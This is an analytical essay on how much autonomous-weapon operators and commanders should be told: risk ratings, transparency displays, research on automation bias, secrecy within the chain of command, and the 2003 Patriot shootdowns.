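A ship's defensive gun carries a high risk and leaves its operator almost no time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. The gun might fire on a returning friendly helicopter, which is a reason to tell the operator a great deal, but she can't read much in 20 seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest special rules for such weapons, with a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile. They accept that people may be unable to follow some defensive functions at all.

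The detailed information can go to the person who makes the earlier decisions. Hours before any missile appears, the ship's commander decides when to switch the gun to automatic and in which directions it may fire. She has time then to learn that the gun sometimes mistakes slow helicopters for missiles, and can keep the helicopters' approach route out of its field of fire. The operator gets a simple display and practises until she recognises the one or two errors she could still stop.

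A weapon's intended use can also exempt it from senior review even when an accident would be severe. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base may be exempt because it protects people and its targets are equipment. If the base is next to a civilian airport, the worst accident is the loss of an airliner. Fewer senior officials examine an exempt weapon, so the base commander may be the most senior person to consider the danger to that airport's flights. This is a reason to tell her more about the weapon's failures.

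High autonomy doesn't always require a long briefing. Nobody supervised the CAPTOR mine, but friendly submarine crews needed little more than an accurate chart to avoid it. A semi-autonomous missile with a large warhead may require a fuller briefing, because one wrong choice by its operator could destroy a block of flats.

### The incentive to understate risk

Requiring more disclosure and a more senior signature for higher risks gives people an incentive to rate risks lower. In the worked hazard, engineers assumed that people would be near the transmitter half the time. If they had assumed 15 per cent, the probability would have been 0.0009 instead of 0.003, the risk would have been serious instead of high, and the project would not have needed a meeting with the acquisition executive. The engineers could have chosen the lower figure without lying, because they had no data on how often technicians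 stand beside radars.

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of likelihood and severity are partly subjective, so two organisations may rate similar weapons differently, and an organisation may change its rating of the same weapon from year to year. They warn that developers and operators who see the ratings as arbitrary may stop taking the rules seriously.

Pressure to hurry makes a low rating more attractive. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of 5 November required officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone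 guidance*). Many of these weapons are not autonomous, but the incentive would be the same for those that are. Delay can get people killed if a hostile drone gets through. But a reviewer who asks for ten more trials now goes on record as causing a delay, and may face no consequences for accepting a doubtful estimate instead.

The September memorandum also makes the task force a repository for shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures. Sharing these could make it harder for each project to invent figures that suit it. It could also spread mistakes, for example if a base beside an airport reuses an assessment made for a base in the desert.

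Replacing graded rules with a single standard would not solve the problem, because no one standard suits both a ship's gun and a drone. Officers can also overstate risk to pass a difficult decision to someone else.

Some safeguards make it harder to understate the risk. The testers, who don't answer for the project's schedule, could supply the probabilities. The users' representative could see the assumptions as well as the result. A rating based on few trials could move up a level, as Blanchard and colleagues propose. A force could also require that every tactical commander be told the weapon's known failures and the conditions in which nobody has tested it, whatever the rating. The rating would still determine who signs for the radar drone, but the commander at the airfield would hear about the five trials regardless.

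## How much detail operators and commanders can put to use

Even if the commander at the airfield has heard about the five trials and her operator's display shows every signal the drone has found, both still have to make sense of the information, the operator perhaps within seconds. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether extra information helps people use automated systems. Most of these experiments changed what an operator sees on a screen, so they are a better guide to displays than to the briefings and summaries commanders receive.

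The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine distinguish a transparent display from an explanation. A transparent display gives people "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system" (quoted in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). An explanation gives the reasoning behind something the system has already done or recommended. If the radar drone turns towards a different signal, the operator needs a display that shows the turn while she can still stop the attack.

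The distinction is less clear when a display shows the system's reasons before the operator has to decide. Wood doubts that such reasons help soldiers during an attack, and many of the experiments test a similar claim.

### Three levels of transparency

Much of the military research uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed. An "agent" is software that acts or gives advice with some independence, and situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes the model's three levels. The last column applies them to the radar drone in semi-autonomous mode.

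| Level | What the operator learns | For the radar drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the system is doing and plans to do | It has found two signals and proposes to attack the northern one |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The northern signal is stronger and a closer match to an enemy radar |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, often with the uncertainty | It should arrive in 90 seconds, but the radar may switch off before then |

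The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display also contains levels 1 and 2. The status information that Directive 3000.09 requires corresponds roughly to level 1. In the original model, level 3 also includes the system's past performance and likelihood of error. A display that gave only the forecast in the table would omit these, and the operator might never learn about the five trials with a second transmitter.

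### Choosing between unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants play an operator who completed missions by giving orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency led participants to use the software's advice more accurately, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Participants also trusted the software more.

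Tatasciore and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 131 Australian undergraduates each completed 200 missions. In each mission, software called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles as Plan A, and the student either agreed or chose Plan B. The better vehicle depended on how quickly each could arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would burn. The importance of these factors varied between missions, and conditions could change the figures. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time.

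For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the Recommender had made its calculations, which conditions it had included and how it predicted they would affect each plan. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. One likely reason is that the display did some of the comparing they would otherwise have done in their heads.

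But people can become "more accurate" by accepting more right advice or by rejecting more wrong advice. In two earlier experiments by members of the same team, the improvement came more from accepting right advice, and the fuller display also made people more likely to agree with advice in general. An invented example shows how that can be dangerous. Suppose the Recommender gives right advice in 150 missions and wrong advice in 50. With the basic display, people accept 80 per cent of the right advice and reject 60 per cent of the wrong advice, so they make 150 correct decisions. With the fuller display, they accept 92 per cent of the right advice but reject only 54 per cent of the wrong advice. They now make 165 correct decisions, but they follow wrong advice 23 times instead of 20.

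Those three extra mistakes matter little if they only waste fuel. For the radar drone, rejecting correct advice lets an enemy radar survive until the next attempt, while accepting wrong advice may kill the technicians at the airfield. Anyone choosing a display for a weapon should therefore ask for the two error rates separately. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore's team also describes, a more transparent display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and worse overall at telling correct advice from wrong.

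The effect of more detail also depends on how reliable the system is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested a fuller and a sparser display, each with more and less reliable versions of the Recommender. The fuller display helped people reject the Recommender's mistakes when they knew it was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, possibly because they no longer examined the display closely. Operators of a weapon that has passed its tests are more likely to be in the second situation.

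In a 2025 experiment reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied whether people received a recommendation. Extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most without one, and people without one did seem to study the information more closely. This gives some support to starting a commander's summary with a clear instruction, such as a minimum distance from other transmitters, and putting the figures underneath. But the participants were choosing vehicles on a screen, and a commander reading a page before an operation has more time.

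### Showing how sure the system is

Hurley wants uncrewed jets to send a confidence estimate with every sensor reading. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a simpler version by telling 67 of their students, for each recommendation, whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload, though the students did use them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice, and took longer to decide.

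In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, pilots had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Those who saw an up-to-date confidence level were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. In two other studies, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and a confidence estimate didn't help them, whether it was a rating, a percentage or odds. Alarms with an intermediate warning such as "potentially too high" have produced better results than alarms with only two settings.

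The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed in other ways too. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), users appeared to find an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better. A force that chose a display by asking operators which one they liked might therefore choose the one they perform worse with.

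### What the reviews found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest review of these experiments. It covers 17 studies, about half of them on military tasks, selected from 1,714 articles published from 2000 to January 2021. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload, but the results varied with the task and with how well the display integrated the new information.

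Two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, were less favorable. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and the other called the attempts to validate the leading models incomplete or inconclusive. But the SAT model's developers reported consistent results across their own studies. Taken together, the evidence suggests that showing a system's reasoning often helps people who must accept or reject its proposals, but a force can't assume that a particular display will help without testing it.

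### How the Vincennes crew misread correct data

A crew can also have the right data and misread them. Before the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might.

Aegis showed altitude as a number on the operators' small screens, but not on the large displays in front of the captain. During a gun battle with Iranian boats, an operator had to remember one number and compare it with the next to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An arrow pointing up would have contained less information than the numbers, but it would have been much harder to misread. The captain depended on what people told him, so an operator's mistake reached him as a plain report that the aircraft was descending.

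*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. It says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The output was less clear than this suggests, because the crew had to piece the identification together from separate readings. Wood's explanation, which includes the poor interface and bad communication, fits the altitude error better. More training in trusting the machine would not have been enough if the operators couldn't easily see what it had recorded.

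### Who follows wrong advice

Two experiments on security decisions tested how people's background affects their use of AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

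People with the least AI background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after a suggestion from the AI. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. "Background" combined how much people had heard about AI, their experience of programming and AI applications, and two quiz questions so hard that only 25 people answered both correctly. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

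The survey result is a reason for caution about the one-hour AI briefing a busy general might receive. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course, so it cannot show that a short briefing makes anyone more gullible. The percentages also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower percentage isn't always better.

People who already trusted AI more than average were more likely to follow a system described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" than one still in testing. For people who trusted AI less, the description mattered less than their general opinion of the technology.

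In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice from AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice from AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
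| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The first two rows cover only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. For rounds in which an AI gave wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, AI background and skill at the task.

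The last two rows matter most for disclosure. The cadets relied more on a tested adviser than an untested one, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between them. This suggests that some people, but not all, can use even a vague sentence about testing. The result doesn't show how anyone would use a real test report of 50 trials.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar tools had spread widely, and the cadets took part three years later. The cadets were better than the civilians at resisting wrong advice but no better at accepting right advice. Some of their reluctance to accept it may have come from confidence in their own first answers rather than distrust of AI.

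### Whether senior and junior officers differ

Surveys suggest that senior officers trust military AI less than future officers do. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for higher command, about their trust in hypothetical AI systems. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for strikes by a system with no human to hold accountable.

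A month later, Lushenko put the same kind of questions to nearly 500 officer cadets. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the cadets trusted such systems more than senior officers did and were more willing to accept errors in identifying targets, particularly when the system contributed most to the mission. This doesn't contradict the West Point results, because Lushenko compared cadets' opinions with senior officers' opinions, while Kahn and colleagues compared cadets' decisions with civilians' decisions.

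The surveys do not show whether serving lieutenants differ from colonels. The cadets were not yet officers, the senior officers were a convenience sample, and rank made only a limited difference within the senior group. Still, a force should be careful about assuming that a false-positive rate will worry a new lieutenant as much as it worries the colonel who wrote the briefing. The rate may have more effect if the briefing also says how many civilian lorries on the road in question the weapon would mistake for targets at that rate.

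Senior officers may support a weapon they don't trust. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says military culture has taught them to do this because their leaders present such capabilities as essential to staying ahead of an adversary. In the same episode, Sparrow warns against deferring to younger people just because they grew up with digital technology, since they may be used to it without understanding it.

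Soldiers ask for a good deal of information. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports several sets of answers collected for a US Army laboratory, including 88 written questionnaires about lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents wanted to know how a weapon tells friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and its safe and maximum ranges. Those who would make the decisions especially wanted to try the weapon in bad conditions. If they couldn't, they wanted to hear from soldiers who had, and to see test results from people with no stake in the weapon.

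Most of these requests are for measured performance and operating limits, though respondents also wanted the system to show how it reached its output. People who ask for information may not use it well, as the students with the confidence labels showed. But the requests are a sensible starting point for a force writing a summary, and some are for things that no display can supply.

### What training can add

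A display can show the operator which signal the drone has picked, but she can safely experience it picking the wrong one only in training. A simulator in which the drone always works may teach her to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Trainers could therefore include more failures than the drone is likely to have in service, such as when a second transmitter switches on late. They would have to tell trainees that the failure rate had been raised, or the trainees might start rejecting good targets.

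Training can also make checking a habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best defences against automation bias make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An operator of the radar drone could practise comparing the signal it has chosen with a map of known civilian transmitters before she looks at the drone's explanation. The map is separate evidence, whereas the explanation comes from the software that may have made the mistake.

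Feedback helps people learn how good their own judgment is. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants who got every practice picture right later changed their answers after 18 per cent of the AI's suggestions, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Relying more on your own judgment after doing well in practice is sensible if the practice is a fair test. An operator who has practised only on clear signals may become confident just because the cases were easy, so trainers should give her difficult ones and score separately how often she accepts bad targets and how often she refuses good ones.

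Commanders need a different kind of practice. A trainer could give a commander the two-page summary for the drone, ask her to plan an attack beside the airfield, and see whether she asks about other transmitters. If she quotes the 92 per cent success rate and orders the launch without asking, either the summary or her training has failed. The Vincennes case suggests that commanders and operators should also practise talking to each other, so that a commander who hears "it's descending" asks "from what altitude to what?"

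Good individual training can't make up for bad orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and Horowitz and Kahn blame the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 partly on established practice that favoured the automated settings. An operator ordered to accept the drone's choice unless she can prove it wrong within six seconds may follow bad advice even if she has no bias.

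### From the laboratory to combat

In Tatasciore's experiment, a student saw about 50 wrong recommendations in 200 missions. The radar drone succeeded in 44 of 45 trials when its target was alone, so an operator in those conditions would see perhaps four or five failures in 200 launches. She would have fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like and more reason to stop looking. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when she needs to step in. Experiments with a system that is often wrong may therefore make displays seem more useful for catching errors than they would be with a reliable weapon.

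The students were not under fire, and no enemy was trying to fool the Recommender. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. These conditions could make a detailed display harder to use, or they could make an operator value one more if it does the comparing for her. We can't tell from the existing experiments which effect is stronger.

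How well the findings carry over also depends on the weapon's mode. Accepting or rejecting the Recommender's proposals is fairly close to operating the radar drone in semi-autonomous mode, but less like supervised mode, in which the drone attacks unless the operator stops it. Kahn and colleagues measured only whether people followed wrong advice. They could not measure whether people failed to act when a system gave no warning, which may be the more dangerous error for a supervisor. In unsupervised mode there is no display, so the research on displays hardly applies.

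The largest gap in the evidence concerns commanders. None of these experiments tested whether officers make better decisions about launching a weapon when they are given its test results, so it is still unknown whether a commander would make better use of two pages or ten.

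## Deciding what to keep secret inside the chain of command

Security rules may stop a commander from reading either the two pages or the ten. Armed forces withhold weapon details from their own people because every extra reader gives an enemy another chance to learn them. An enemy may capture troops near the front along with their manuals and tablets, and anyone in the chain may lose a document, talk carelessly or sell what they know.

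Some facts stay useful to an enemy for years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom Marijan quotes, points out that adversaries have a reason to steer a war toward situations the AI wasn't trained for. An enemy who has read the test report knows which situations those are. But the same report may be what the commander most needs, as the invented example of the radar-hunting drone illustrates.

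| Fact about the drone | Value to an enemy | Value to the tactical commander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contents of its signal library | High, for years | Almost none |
| The results of the five trials with a second transmitter | High, until engineers fix the fault | High |
| The time and area of tonight's launch | High, until the attack is over | High, and nearby troops need them too |

The force can keep the target library secret without making the commander's decision any worse, and it can disclose the time and area shortly before the launch. The trial results are harder to handle, because hiding them from the enemy may mean hiding them from the commander too.

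### Classification and compartments

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do. A clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, that person must also need the information for their duties, so a colonel with a Top Secret clearance can't open every Secret file.

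A special access programme adds further restrictions. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows one when a law requires it, or when the threat to some information is exceptional and ordinary protection isn't enough. Access must be limited to the fewest people necessary. Each must have a clearance and a need to know, pass extra security checks, and contribute to running or overseeing the programme.

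The Department of Defense's companion instruction, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), requires someone already inside the programme to nominate each newcomer. Some programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning that even their existence is secret. A commander can't ask to join a programme she has never heard of, so she depends on an insider realising that she needs access.

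The instruction also separates programmes meant for wide use across the forces from more restricted "strategic enabler" programmes. Each service or agency may delegate the power to admit people to wide-use programmes to the lowest practical level, while the programme manager or a central office keeps that power for strategic enablers. If a force expects brigades to launch a weapon, the first category is much more practical, because a brigade that loses its only briefed planner may need another within hours.

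### Planning with weapons that few people may see

American commanders plan with such capabilities through a process called integrated joint special technical operations. In "inclusion", one of its two main steps, the combatant commands learn about a capability but get no authority to use it. This should happen as soon as the capability has a potential use in operations or officials expect it to have one within 36 months.

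"Apportionment" lets a combatant commander plan with the capability and settles who may authorise its use. The organisation that owns a capability must normally propose apportionment at least 18 months before the planned start of service or once tests have shown that the capability works, whichever comes first. The request must include a written legal review, a recommendation on who should authorise use and enough information for planning. Before the deputy secretary of defense decides on the request, officials must consider whether they could safely remove some or all of the information from the special access system.

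An officer in each combatant command controls which programmes enter it. The Marine Corps also has special technical operations administrators who, according to MOS Roadmap's *8016*, advise planners on specific programmes and run the security for each one. So a small cleared staff can fit a secret weapon into a plan while most of the headquarters learns only its own tasks.

This system suits a weapon that a combatant commander releases once or twice in a war, but it suits the radar drone less well because the officer who authorises a launch may be several levels further down. A cleared planner could draw the search area to avoid the airfield, but a tactical commander who later had to move the area wouldn't know why it had that shape. The instruction also doesn't require that planners receive test results broken down by condition, although "enough information for planning" ought to include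 them.

### When the missing fact isn't a secret

More clearances help only if secrecy is the reason a commander doesn't know something. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, distinguishes three causes of opacity in AI: deliberate concealment, a lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a model works and how people think. He expects military systems to have all three and considers the mismatch the hardest to deal with. Even an expert who could trace every calculation in a neural network might find no reasoning that a person would recognise.

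Staff can usually find out why a commander doesn't understand something about the weapon by putting her question to an engineer who knows it. If the engineer knows the answer but isn't allowed to share it, the problem is secrecy, and someone can change the rules or write a summary the commander may read. If the engineer answers freely but the commander can't follow, she needs training or a plainer explanation. If the engineer doesn't know either, clearance and training won't help, and the force has to rely on tests and tight operating limits.

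A refusal on security grounds can hide whether anyone knows the answer. A commander who hears "that's classified" will probably assume that somebody does, when the testers may never have looked. The person who refuses should at least tell her whether an answer exists, which would seldom help an enemy much.

Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information the system used to identify it and how the system weighed that information. He is writing about models that nobody understands, but his argument applies just as well when the information exists and the commander isn't allowed to see it.

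### Suppliers' secrets

The manufacturer may also want to keep its software and training data secret from competitors, and may be reluctant to show a customer its failed trials. Marijan wants armed forces to require suppliers to document in detail how they developed and tested an AI system, including any known limitations or biases. She adds that armed forces need a way to check the certificates suppliers issue for their own products, because developers can manipulate those certificates.

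Documents are of limited use if the contract lets only the purchasing office read them. For the radar drone, the contract should allow the force to:

- test the drone in conditions of its own choosing, without the supplier's permission
- see the supplier's failed trials as well as its successful ones
- use the results in its own manuals, briefings and simulators
- pass the operating limits and relevant results to allies who will work beside the drone
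- question the supplier's engineers after an accident

A few government testers could examine the code under a confidentiality agreement and write down what users need to know, so none of this requires the supplier to publish its software. The force should settle these rights before it buys the drone, because it will have less bargaining power once its units depend on it.

The special access rules can also leave a supplier better informed than the customer's officers. Contractors may see the secret information their contract covers, so an engineer at the factory might know about the five trials when the commander beside the airfield does not.

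### What too much secrecy costs

The US Navy developed the Mark 6 exploder to set off a torpedo beneath a ship and break its keel. Work began in 1922 under what the U.S. Naval Institute calls "a cloak of extreme secrecy", and the first tests followed in 1926. The Navy wrote a service manual but, for security reasons, locked it in a safe instead of printing it, according to a Wikipedia article copied on Knowledge (XXG). Submarines went to war with a defective, poorly tested version, which the Navy replaced only in September 1943. Inadequate testing was probably the larger fault, but crews with a manual would have had a better chance of telling a faulty exploder from their own mistakes.

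Similar complaints are common today. An article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes information operations capabilities that are hidden from the people who are supposed to use them. Those people can't experiment, train or plan with them, so the capabilities never become usable weapons. In a passage quoted by Fox News, *Over-classification*, a 2023 report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, describes battlefield units that often used commercial satellite pictures because they couldn't get better images from a special access programme.

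People also break rules that they can't work with. The Washington Times (2004) described a report that found American secrecy rules out of date or impossible to apply in operations, and widely violated. Troops improvised ways to protect video from Predator drones. In such cases, the information spreads and nobody controls where it goes.

Secrecy can leave an asset unprotected. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had left many of its most sensitive assets out of its protection plans because they were too secret to identify (Aftergood, 2008, *Some Classified DoD Assets Are Too Secret to Protect*). A radar drone could also go unprotected if nobody told friendly air-defence crews to expect it.

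None of these cases involves an autonomous weapon, and several rest on interviews with people who were already unhappy with the system. Successful secrecy also leaves less evidence, because nobody can count the ambushes it prevented. Still, there is good reason to expect too much secrecy rather than too little. Goitein (2023) told the Senate that officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect sensitive information, but that no one has ever faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. An official who withholds the results of the five trials from a commander is unlikely to be blamed if that commander destroys a civilian radar.

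One remedy is to make officials justify the highest level of protection. Around the start of 2024, the Pentagon adopted a policy that requires a technical reason for giving a space programme special access status, so a service can no longer impose it simply as a matter of policy, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). The same requirement would make sense for autonomous weapons.

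On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) reports that a small deployment is due within six months. If it succeeds, the system is to become the single reference for all of the Defense Department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

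Feinberg's memorandum blames outdated procedures for delaying the release of important information, eroding public trust and producing incorrect classifications. It says these errors make it harder for forces to work together, slow innovation and trap "vital data in stovepipes". An Air Force notice in August had reported high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

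Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence and Vincent that automation could reduce such mistakes but also make new ones faster. An enemy might piece together a secret from several harmless-looking documents, and quicker release could make that easier. For the radar drone, software might detect that a test report is marked higher than the rules require. A person would still have to decide whether the commander's need to know about the five trials outweighs the risk of an enemy learning about them.

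### Four ways to brief people who can't see the file

The first option is a summary at a lower classification. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, told Defense One (2023) that its analysts can tailor a product's classification to its intended audience. Testers could do the same by writing the page for tactical commanders first and putting the sensitive details in an annex. The page might say that the weapon often attacks the wrong radar when another transmitter is active nearby, and that few trials have been run. This omits the figures and the cause, but it would probably change the commander's decision beside the airfield. A summary is easy to copy and works without a radio link. Its author might cut something the commander needs, so someone who has read the whole file should check that a commander with only the summary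 would make the same decision as one who had read it all.

Limits without reasons, such as an order to keep the drone five kilometres from other transmitters, reveal less and are easier to follow. But an enemy who captures the order could guess at the weakness. The force could hide the exact figure by ordering eight kilometres, but that would make the forbidden circle around each transmitter about two and a half times as large and rule out some safe attacks. A commander who doesn't know the reason for a limit may also decide under pressure that 4.5 kilometres is close enough, or may not realise that a transmitter on a passing ship counts. The order should therefore name someone she can ask.

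That person could be a cleared adviser in the headquarters, as in special technical operations. An adviser can answer questions that a summary doesn't cover, such as whether a row of new steel tanks matters, without handing over the file. This works well for a planned strike but badly for a unit that has lost its communications or has ten minutes to decide. The commander also has to take the answer on trust. Letting the adviser forbid a launch without giving reasons is safer than letting the adviser approve one without giving reasons, because after an approval the commander still has to judge the danger to civilians with a fact missing.

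Finally, the force can bar people who can't be told enough from using the weapon. This is the most cautious choice, and the right one when neither a summary nor a limit would reveal a danger that could change the decision. But people may die if the enemy radar keeps working or the unit falls back on a less accurate weapon. The force could instead reserve the decision for a more senior commander who has access, but that officer may know less about the ground. The apportionment request must already include a recommendation on who may authorise a secret weapon's use. Officials could refuse to set that level below the lowest rank they are willing to brief.

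A force can combine these methods. For the radar drone, every unit could get the limit and the one-page summary, with an adviser at brigade headquarters for difficult cases. The force could reserve unsupervised launches near civilian transmitters for commanders who have read the trial results.

### Allied units under one commander

Suppose an American platoon with the radar drone joins a brigade under a Dutch commander. She would normally decide whether to attack, but only Americans may be allowed to see the drone's trial results. The Netherlands has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 applies to her decision whatever the Americans choose to tell her.

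According to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, one of the three main disputes within NATO during its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo was whether the United States had the right to keep some sensitive information in US-only channels. *Over-classification* (2023) reports complaints from senior American officials and close allies that excessive secrecy has hampered, and sometimes prevented, joint work in space.

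Current American policy is to share special access information with foreign governments as far as practicable, but the procedure is slow. Under the Department of Defense instruction, only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense may approve disclosure, unless they delegate the power. The two governments need a security agreement, the ally must protect the information as strictly as the United States does, and the request must state how many foreign posts will have access. Nobody could complete these steps on the night of an attack, so it is better to write a version for allies when officials apportion the capability, since they have to consider foreign disclosure then anyway.

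Without such a version, an American officer could still make the final decision on each launch. The Dutch commander would know where the civilians and her own troops were, and the American would know about the five trials, so neither could judge the attack alone. The American would need to hear her whole plan and be free to refuse the launch without explaining why. If the Dutch brought a secret Dutch drone to an American brigade, the positions would be reversed, because the Dutch government would control access to its special access information unless it had delegated that power to the Pentagon.

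Troops near the target, such as a Dutch air-defence crew, still have to know when to switch off their radar, even if they aren't allowed to know what kind of weapon is coming.

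## Passing on known faults and software changes

People who are cleared to know about a fault may still not be told about it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Army tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but its crews had learned to trust it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot system as a psychologist, much of it for the Army. Patriot can't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

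### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They tried identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange between radars and aircraft, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

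According to the ministry's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. Either way, unless they already knew the symbol could be wrong, they had little time to work that out.

Several groups knew about parts of the problem. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, but the finding never reached operator training or procedures. He leaves open whether users were never told or were told and did little about it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found separately that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper repair.

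Pilots were worried too. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 and killed him.

The Ministry of Defence found that the crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the particular missiles Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. Hawley adds that the Army let users keep believing the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

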